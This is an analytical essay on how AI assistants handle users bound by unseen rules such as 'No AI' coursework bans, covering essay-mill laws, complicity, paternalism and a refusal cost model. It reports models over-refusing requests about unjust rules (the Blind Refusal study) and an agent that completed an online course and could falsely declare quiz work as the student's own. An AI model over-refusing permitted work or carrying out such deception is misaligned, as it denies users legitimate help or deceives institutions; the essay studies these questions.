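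The test is lenient in one way, because the judge is the developer's own model, and a model that misinterprets a rule may also miss another model's violation of it. The researchers present the test as a minimum that any developer should meet. The figure covers all kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often a tutor gives away the answer, and the models are now more than a year old. It does show that reading a company's rules can't replace testing its product.

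Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the new Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The older algebra example has the same weakness, because the developer has given a clear order and the student has clearly defied it. A model could learn that example perfectly and still not know what to do when a user pastes in a sheet with a vague request and there is no developer.

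A model can also break a student's rule by editing too much, as models did with student essays in a study by Abdulhai and colleagues. If a course allows only grammar correction, a student who asks for exactly that may get back a text she isn't allowed to submit. Advice about bad intentions wouldn't have helped, because no one intended to break the rule.

### Requests for academic fraud

Early in 2026, Alexander Alemi and Paul Ginsparg tested 13 language models with requests ranging from innocent questions about publishing research to deliberate academic fraud, such as making up results. Alemi is a researcher at Anthropic but was working in a personal capacity, and Ginsparg is the physicist who founded the preprint server arXiv. The Claude models resisted the fraudulent requests best. Versions of xAI's Grok and older GPT models did worst, but none was completely reliable.

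The ranking would be more convincing if someone with no connection to Anthropic repeated the test, and several of the models have since been replaced. The size of the differences between models is more informative than which model came first. Someone who wants a fraudulent paper needs only one willing model, so one company's caution protects its own reputation more than the journals.

The test also provides little evidence about ordinary coursework. A model that always refuses to invent data for a scientific paper may well accept "Write 600 words on free buses" every time, because only the first request shows its purpose and a harm that reaches beyond the person asking.

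Evidence about everyday use suggests that AI assistants often help with requests that may break a rule. For its April 2025 report *How University Students Use Claude*, Anthropic analysed about 575,000 anonymised conversations from accounts with university email addresses. In 47% of them, students wanted an answer or a finished piece of text with little back-and-forth. Some asked for answers to multiple-choice questions, and some for help rewording texts to avoid plagiarism detection.

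The 47% also covers students who want the answer to a practice question or a summary of a reading, so it isn't a rate of cheating. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't see what the students were allowed to do. But the purpose of the request to avoid plagiarism detection is fairly clear from its wording, and the constitution published nine months later gives Claude a reason to decline in cases like this.

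### Agents that take the course

With an *agent*, an AI system that can operate a browser or other software, a student no longer has to copy out the answer. The agent can open the course website, read the material, answer the quiz and submit it. In 2025 a user of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, posted a video of the agent working through an online course for him. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied, "Absolutely don't do this."

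A video of one course doesn't show how often agents succeed or how many students use them. But as with OpenAI's usage policy, the company disapproved of the use and its product still carried it out.

OpenAI's rules cover agents in more detail than chatbots because agents act in the world. Suppose the student tells an agent to complete this week's quiz, and the course website has a box she must tick to confirm that the answers are her own work. The 2025 Spec classes deception as a high-risk activity, which an agent may not engage in without explicit authorisation in its instructions. "Do my quiz" doesn't explicitly authorise a false declaration, so the agent should at least stop at the box and ask her.

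Submitting the quiz is also hard to undo. OpenAI wants agents to take particular care with irreversible actions, and a cautious agent would leave the answers unsent for her to read. That safeguard is now somewhat weaker because, as Mowshowitz points out, the 2026 version moved the section on side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. He also reports a view that this changes little in practice.

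Like the pasted sheet, the course website's text has no authority over the agent by default. But according to OpenAI's release notes, a change in October 2025 allowed models to give some authority to what they find while using a tool, if this fits what the user wants. An agent asked to finish a quiz therefore follows "Click Next to continue", but it may treat "Do not use AI on this quiz" as no more than information, because that instruction doesn't fit what the user wants.

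A student who pastes an assignment marked "No AI" into a chat has at least had a chance to read the rule. When an agent takes an online quiz for her, it may be the only one to read the rule. She can decide whether to continue if the agent tells her about the rule before answering the first question, but she may never learn of it if the agent just completes the quiz and reports a score.

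## How should an assistant act when it cannot see the rule that binds the user?

An agent that takes an online quiz for a student may find the course's rule on the first page, but a chatbot given only a draft and the words "make this essay better" can't see whether a rule applies. It can help as though there were no rule, refuse in case there is one, or do something in between, and each choice will be wrong for some users.

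### Whose rule is it?

One view is that a course rule is a matter between a student and her school. Only she agreed to it when she enrolled, and the school has its own ways of enforcing it. A shop that sells her a pen doesn't ask what she will write with it. On this view, an assistant that checks whether she is keeping her promises fails to respect her autonomy, because an adult can decide for herself which promises to keep.

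Leaving the decision to the user seems right for a novelist who has promised her writing group to draft without AI. If she breaks her promise, she lets the group down but harms hardly anyone. But a student's mark also affects classmates who wrote their own essays and employers who rely on her degree, and none of them agreed to let her take that risk. Her teacher would blame a friend who wrote the essay for her, even though he, like the assistant, isn't enrolled on the course.

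As an outsider, the assistant has fewer duties than the school. It cannot supervise an exam or ask the student to explain her argument, as the school can. It has no duty to investigate her or guess at rules it hasn't been shown, but it should not ignore a rule she has pasted into the chat.

### Complicity

A person who knowingly helps with someone else's wrongdoing is complicit in it. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, where each airman added almost nothing to the destruction. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributes, what he knows or should know, and how far he shares the wrongdoer's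 purpose.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can know or intend anything. But the company that decides how the model responds can, so the argument applies at least to the company's policy.

By these tests, an assistant that improves an essay for an unknown user is barely complicit even if she turns out to be cheating, because it had no good reason to think she was. If she adds "make it sound like me so my teacher can't tell", her purpose is clear, and disguising the text contributes directly to the deception. Only correcting her commas after she says this would contribute much less.

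The usual excuse for writing a student's essay is that she would otherwise get it from another chatbot. Bernard Williams discussed a similar excuse in 1973, using the case of George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job developing weapons. If George declines, a keener chemist will take it. Williams held that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, so George may have reason to refuse even though someone else will develop the weapons.

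Avoiding complicity is a weaker reason to refuse when the wrong is as minor as cheating on a 600-word essay about buses. Refusing also affects other people, because it turns away the tutor who wanted a specimen answer along with the student who meant to cheat. Complicity is a good reason to refuse when the deception is plain, but not a good reason to treat every essay as suspect.

### Protecting the user from herself

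An assistant might also refuse for the student's sake, because she will learn little from an essay she didn't write. The experiment with Turkish high-school students showed that this risk is real, at least in mathematics.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good does not justify forcing an adult to do anything, though others may reason with her or try to persuade her. His objection may not cover a company that won't write an essay, since the company isn't forcing anyone, but Seana Shiffrin argued in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that refusing to help can be paternalistic too. In her example, someone won't help a friend build shelves because he thinks the friend relies too much on others. He could have declined because he was tired, but instead he substituted his own judgement about his friend's life for his friend's.

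Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge suggests that it is better to warn the user and let her decide. A passer-by may pull the man back if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and leave the choice to him. A student who hasn't noticed the line "No AI" is like the man who doesn't know about the bridge, and an assistant can warn her in one sentence. If she already knows the rule, she doesn't need the warning.

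Mill made an exception for children, and a 14-year-old doing algebra homework has a weaker claim than an adult to decide how much to learn. But the child's parents and teachers have a better claim to decide than a software company does. A school can hand over some of that authority by buying a tutoring app that gives hints.

Whether the user learns also has little to do with whether a rule forbids the help. A student can learn nothing from an essay that her course allowed AI to write. A professor may have nothing left to learn about reviewing, but she still shouldn't have a chatbot write a confidential peer review. Concern for the user's learning can justify offering a different kind of help, but it is a poor guide to which rules an assistant should respect.

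### Rules that deserve less deference

Some rules are bad, and an assistant that treats them all alike will sometimes help to enforce an injustice. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, sort the reasons for not complying with a rule into four families. Each has a counterpart in rules about AI writing:

| Why the rule may not deserve compliance | An example about AI help |
|---|---|
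| Whoever made it had no authority to | a school bans AI from a student's private blog |
| Its content is indefensible | a newspaper's rule, read literally, forbids a spell-checker |
| The institution applies it unfairly | a teacher announces a ban after the class has handed in its essays |
| This person has a good reason to break it | a student with a broken wrist needs software that also tidies her dictation |

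Pattison and colleagues had a model write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule, including a control group in which the rule was fair. They sent the requests to 18 configurations of models such as Claude, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4. The models refused 75.4% of the requests about bad rules, even though automated checks had removed every case in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. Where helping required no dangerous knowledge, they still refused 59.6%. In more than half the refusals, the models discussed what was wrong with the rule.

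An answer counts as a refusal in these figures if it sympathised or suggested a legal route but didn't help the user do what she asked. Some of those answers may have been good advice, since a tenant with an unfair landlord might do better with a complaint than a trick. The models that refused least were not the best at telling bad rules from fair ones. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules, but also with 33.5% of those about fair ones.

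The study gives little support to a student who wants to get around an ordinary "No AI" rule. A reasonable person could easily defend that rule, so it would have failed the study's checks. The requests also contained all the facts needed to judge the rule, whereas a real assistant hears only the user's side. A student who calls her teacher's ban unfair may be right, or she may just want help finishing an essay before a deadline.

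An assistant can reasonably believe a student more readily when she asks for only a little help. If she says that her dyslexia adviser has approved grammar software, the assistant can correct her grammar without asking for proof, because she would gain little if the claim were false. The same claim is a poor reason to write the whole essay for her. If the rule is unfair, the assistant can help her write to the course leader, which might get it changed for her classmates too.

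Pattison and colleagues' imaginary users named the rule and asked for help evading it, and assistants mostly refused. But Anthropic's usage data suggested that real students who just ask for an answer, without mentioning a rule, often get one. If assistants refuse whenever someone mentions a rule, people will learn not to mention it.

### The laws against essay mills

Essay mills are businesses that write students' assignments for money. Several countries have made them illegal, so legislators have already considered whether helpers should be held responsible when the person they help breaks a rule.

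England's *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* makes it an offence for a business to complete all or part of a student's assignment if nobody could reasonably consider the result her own. The offence covers supplying material written for the assignment that she could use in it. An assignment counts as her own if she had only the help her course permits, so rewriting her essay could be lawful in one course and criminal in another. The student commits no offence merely by using the service, and her school deals with her. Ordinarily a helper shares the blame for what the main wrongdoer did, but here only the helper faces prosecution.

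The Act also addresses helpers who can't see the rule. A provider has a defence if it can prove that it didn't know, and couldn't have found out with reasonable diligence, any one of three things, namely that the student might use the material in her assignment, that she had to complete the assignment personally, or that her course didn't permit the help. A standard contract term stating that customers won't submit the work is not enough by itself. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, a legal study of these laws, cites a 2017 survey that found such disclaimers on all 26 essay-mill websites it examined.

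The study concludes that the English law arguably covers general-purpose chatbots, because it doesn't require intent to help someone cheat. The law probably covers free chatbots too, since the companies behind them are still acting in the course of business. OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty would not protect the company, for the same reason that an essay mill's disclaimer doesn't protect the mill.

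A company whose chatbot received only "make this essay better" would still have a fair claim to the defence, because it had no obvious way to find out about the rule. If the student had also pasted in a sheet saying "No AI", the company's system would have held the rule, even though no employee had read it. A court would have to decide whether that counts as something the company could have known.

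Under Ireland's *Qualifications and Quality Assurance (Education and Training) Act 2012*, as amended in 2019, supplying a student with an assignment is an offence only if the supplier intends to give her an unfair advantage. A chatbot company could usually deny that intent. But the Act requires no such intent for undertaking an assignment or sitting an exam in a student's place, or for giving her answers during an exam. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* argues that these provisions are aimed at human impersonators and probably exclude AI. That reading is harder to defend now that an AI agent can log in and take the exam. The provision on giving answers during an exam also seems to cover a chatbot that solves a photographed question, if the company counts as the person supplying the answer.

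Australia has gone furthest in enforcing its law. In March 2026 its Federal Court ordered the American company Chegg to pay A$500,000 for three breaches. *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*, published by the higher education regulator TEQSA, calls this a first for the country. Subscribers sent Chegg questions, and experts working for its Indian subsidiary answered them. Three students at Monash University submitted the experts' answers to an assignment, a programming task and an exam, and one submission still contained the experts' errors.

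*Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (Lenehan, 2026) concerns human experts, but the judgment is useful for thinking about chatbots. Chegg had trained its experts to look for words such as "exam" and "quiz", told them not to help people cheat, and reminded subscribers of its honour code every time they submitted a question. These safeguards failed, although there was no evidence that Chegg had broken the law deliberately. One task was clearly marked as an assignment, and the other two showed how many marks each question carried, so the experts could have recognised all three as assessed work without asking anyone.

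The law defines a cheating service as providing or undertaking "work" for students, and Lenehan interpreted "work" as the intellectual labour, not the answer it produces. An AI company might argue that no person laboured over a chatbot's essay. But Lenehan added that Chegg would have lost on either meaning, and he warned against reading the law so narrowly that its purpose is defeated. The argument may therefore not help an AI company much, but it is untested.

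The breadth of these laws has worried legitimate helpers. IPEd, Australia's institute for editors, reports in *Deterring academic cheating services* that there were fears the country's law would cover ordinary editing when it was being drafted. Government Technology reports that some of the laws could in theory outlaw tools close to autocorrect. However, *Prosecution of contract cheating*, from the Irish regulator QQI, counts services that paraphrase a text to get it past plagiarism software as contract cheating.

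The laws undermine the view that a course rule concerns only the student and her school, but they don't show that every chatbot should refuse to write essays. Legislators had in mind businesses that depend on cheating, while a general-purpose chatbot also serves the depot manager and the columnist. England's test of reasonable diligence is the part most worth borrowing. It doesn't require a helper to discover every rule, but it doesn't protect one that ignores information it already has.

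### A rough calculation

A simple model helps to show which facts matter most. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. An assistant should refuse a request only if

p × h × d > (1 − p) × b

Here *p* is the chance that the request breaks a binding norm, *h* is the harm if it does, *d* is the share of that harm that refusing would prevent, and *b* is the benefit a legitimate user loses if the assistant refuses. The left side is the harm a refusal can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the resulting loss to honest users.

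Let *b* be 1 and *h* be 5, so that a breach does five times as much harm as the help does good:

| Situation | p | d | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant refuses, and others will help | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | help |
| Every assistant refuses | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | refuse |
| The user pastes in a "No AI" sheet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | refuse |
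| The user states that she is breaking the rule | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | refuse |

In the first row, four in ten requests break a rule, but refusing prevents little harm because nine in ten of those users get the essay elsewhere. With the same users, refusing becomes the better choice if it prevents more than 30% of the harm.

Each company can see, correctly, that refusing alone would achieve almost nothing, so they all help, although the second row shows that they would do better to refuse together. A law that bound them all could raise *d*, but probably not to 0.8, because most of the companies are in the United States and students can download some models and run them on their own computers. Australia has had mixed results against essay mills. Its regulator, TEQSA, blocked 40 websites that had been getting about half a million visits a month, but later received reports that cheating services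 were becoming more aggressive and more often targeting users for blackmail or identity theft. TEQSA suggested that its own blocking and the spread of generative AI might both be responsible.

Evidence about the particular request can matter more than what other companies do. If *d* is 0.1, refusing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A request to improve an essay gives no reason by itself to put *p* that high, but there might be a reason if the user has pasted in a rule that bans such help.

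The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- It gives no weight to complicity. George's refusal would prevent nothing, so the model would tell him to take the job.
- It ignores any benefit to people who break a rule. When *p* is 1 it recommends refusing over the most trivial harm, even if the rule is absurd or the user has a good reason to break it.
- It assumes that users don't adapt. If assistants refuse whenever they see "No AI", students will soon delete that line before pasting, and *d* will fall.
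- It allows only two choices, to help or to refuse.

The last omission is the easiest to correct. Suppose the assistant in the first row offers feedback and an outline instead of the finished essay, and honest users lose only 0.3 of the benefit. Their expected loss is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, slightly less than the 0.2 of harm prevented. This assumes that narrower help prevents as much harm as a refusal. It might prevent more if a student who gets a decent outline decides to write the essay herself, or less if she takes the outline to another chatbot.

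### From silent help to refusal

Between doing everything the user asks and doing nothing, an assistant has at least four other options. Each response is open to a serious objection:

| Response | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| Help silently | a user who missed the rule may get a penalty that one sentence could have prevented |
| Help, with a one-line note about the rule | people who mean to cheat ignore it, and everyone else has to read it |
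| Ask which rule applies | a cheat can lie, and an honest user may not know |
| Offer narrower help | the assistant may hand over the very part the teacher is assessing |
| Decline part of the task | the user can get the missing part by asking again in a new chat |
| Decline all of it | honest users have no appeal, and the others go elsewhere |

The Chegg case supports the objection to the one-line note, because reminders with every question didn't stop three students from cheating. Chegg has since introduced regular reminders for its Australian subscribers, among other measures, and Lenehan had doubts about how well these would work. But a court sees only the students who cheated despite the reminders, and nobody counted those who read the reminder and closed the page. Supporters of the English law hoped for a similar effect. They told Times Higher Education they expected few prosecutions,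 but that students could no longer tell themselves that essay mills were legal. A note is most useful when it contains something the user may not know, such as a rule at the bottom of a long document.

Giving a student an outline instead of a full essay can still replace her own work, because the outline may contain most of what earns the marks. An assistant that wants to leave that work to her has to consider what the task tests. If it can't tell, feedback on something she has already written is safer than a plan.

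An assistant can also state its assumption instead of asking a question. It might correct the student's grammar, mention that it has left her argument and phrasing alone, and offer to do more. She gets help at once without having to explain herself, and she doesn't accidentally receive a rewrite that her course forbids.

### Six requests

If a man asks for a speech for his sister's wedding, the assistant should simply help, because no rule binds him and the guests won't use the speech to judge his prose. Some guests might be disappointed to learn that a chatbot wrote the touching parts, but he should decide how much that matters. The assistant has good reason to ask him for stories about his sister, because a speech without any would be dull.

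Our student pastes in her paragraph about free buses and types "make this essay better", with no other context. The assistant would suit most people who might send this message by correcting the errors, listing any larger suggestions separately and offering a fuller rewrite. A warning about cheating would not suit them, since most have given no sign of it. If she then asks for the rewrite, the assistant should do it. A few users will break a rule this way, but the alternative is to treat all the others as suspects.

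If a user pastes in an assignment sheet that says "No AI" and types "Write this for me", the assistant should point out the rule and decline to write the essay. It can still explain the question, and it can offer to write a sample essay if the sheet is for practice or the user is the teacher. A student who wanted to break the rule would then have to lie to get the essay, and the assistant would be much less complicit because it had acted on a plausible account.

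This answer is stricter than OpenAI's published rules clearly require, and it depends on how much harm a forbidden essay does. With *p* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.1, refusing is better only if that harm is more than about 1.1 times the benefit to an honest user. Someone who considers cheating a private matter could put the harm lower, but that is hard to defend for graded work because cheating also harms classmates and employers. An honest tutor needs to add only one sentence to get the specimen.

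Suppose a job applicant wants a better covering letter. Employers know that applicants get help from friends and careers advisers, so the assistant can draft the letter from facts she supplies. It should decline to invent a qualification, whatever the employer's policy on AI, because the employer would be relying on a falsehood. If she pastes in a writing test from the employer with instructions to work unaided, her request is much closer to the forbidden essay. The assistant should decline to write the answer, but could help her practise on a different test.

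Suppose a researcher pastes in a confidential, unpublished manuscript with the journal's invitation to review it, and asks for a referee's report. The assistant should tell her that the journal may forbid both sharing the manuscript with a chatbot and using a chatbot's judgement in the review, and it should decline to judge the manuscript unless the journal allows it. Refusing can't restore confidentiality, because she has already shared the manuscript, but it can prevent the editor from receiving a chatbot's judgement in place of hers and stop her from uploading the next version. Asking which rule applies is worthwhile here, since she can check with the editor and has a professional reputation to protect. In the meantime, the assistant could explain a statistical method in general terms.

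Without the invitation, the same request might come from the manuscript's author, looking for weaknesses before she submits it. The provost of Dartmouth College asked Claude for a review of that kind. The assistant should help an author who asks for this, because nobody will mistake the result for an independent report.

If a student gives an agent her password and tells it to complete this week's graded quiz, the agent should decline. A chatbot that writes an essay leaves her to read it, change it and decide whether to hand it in, but the agent would answer the questions, tick the box declaring that the work was hers and submit the quiz. The agent would be carrying out the deception itself, and the act looks much like one that Irish law forbids without requiring proof of intent. She could still copy the questions into a chatbot, but she would have to make the false declaration herself.

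The hardest case is an employee who asks an agent to complete her annual safety quiz about machinery she never uses. She may be right that the quiz wastes her time, and hardly anyone would suffer if she skipped it. But her employer will keep a record that she knows the procedures, and may rely on it if she moves to the factory floor. The agent could go through the training material with her or help her ask for an exemption. If the quiz is an ungraded practice test that leaves no such record, the agent can fill in the answers and show her how they work.
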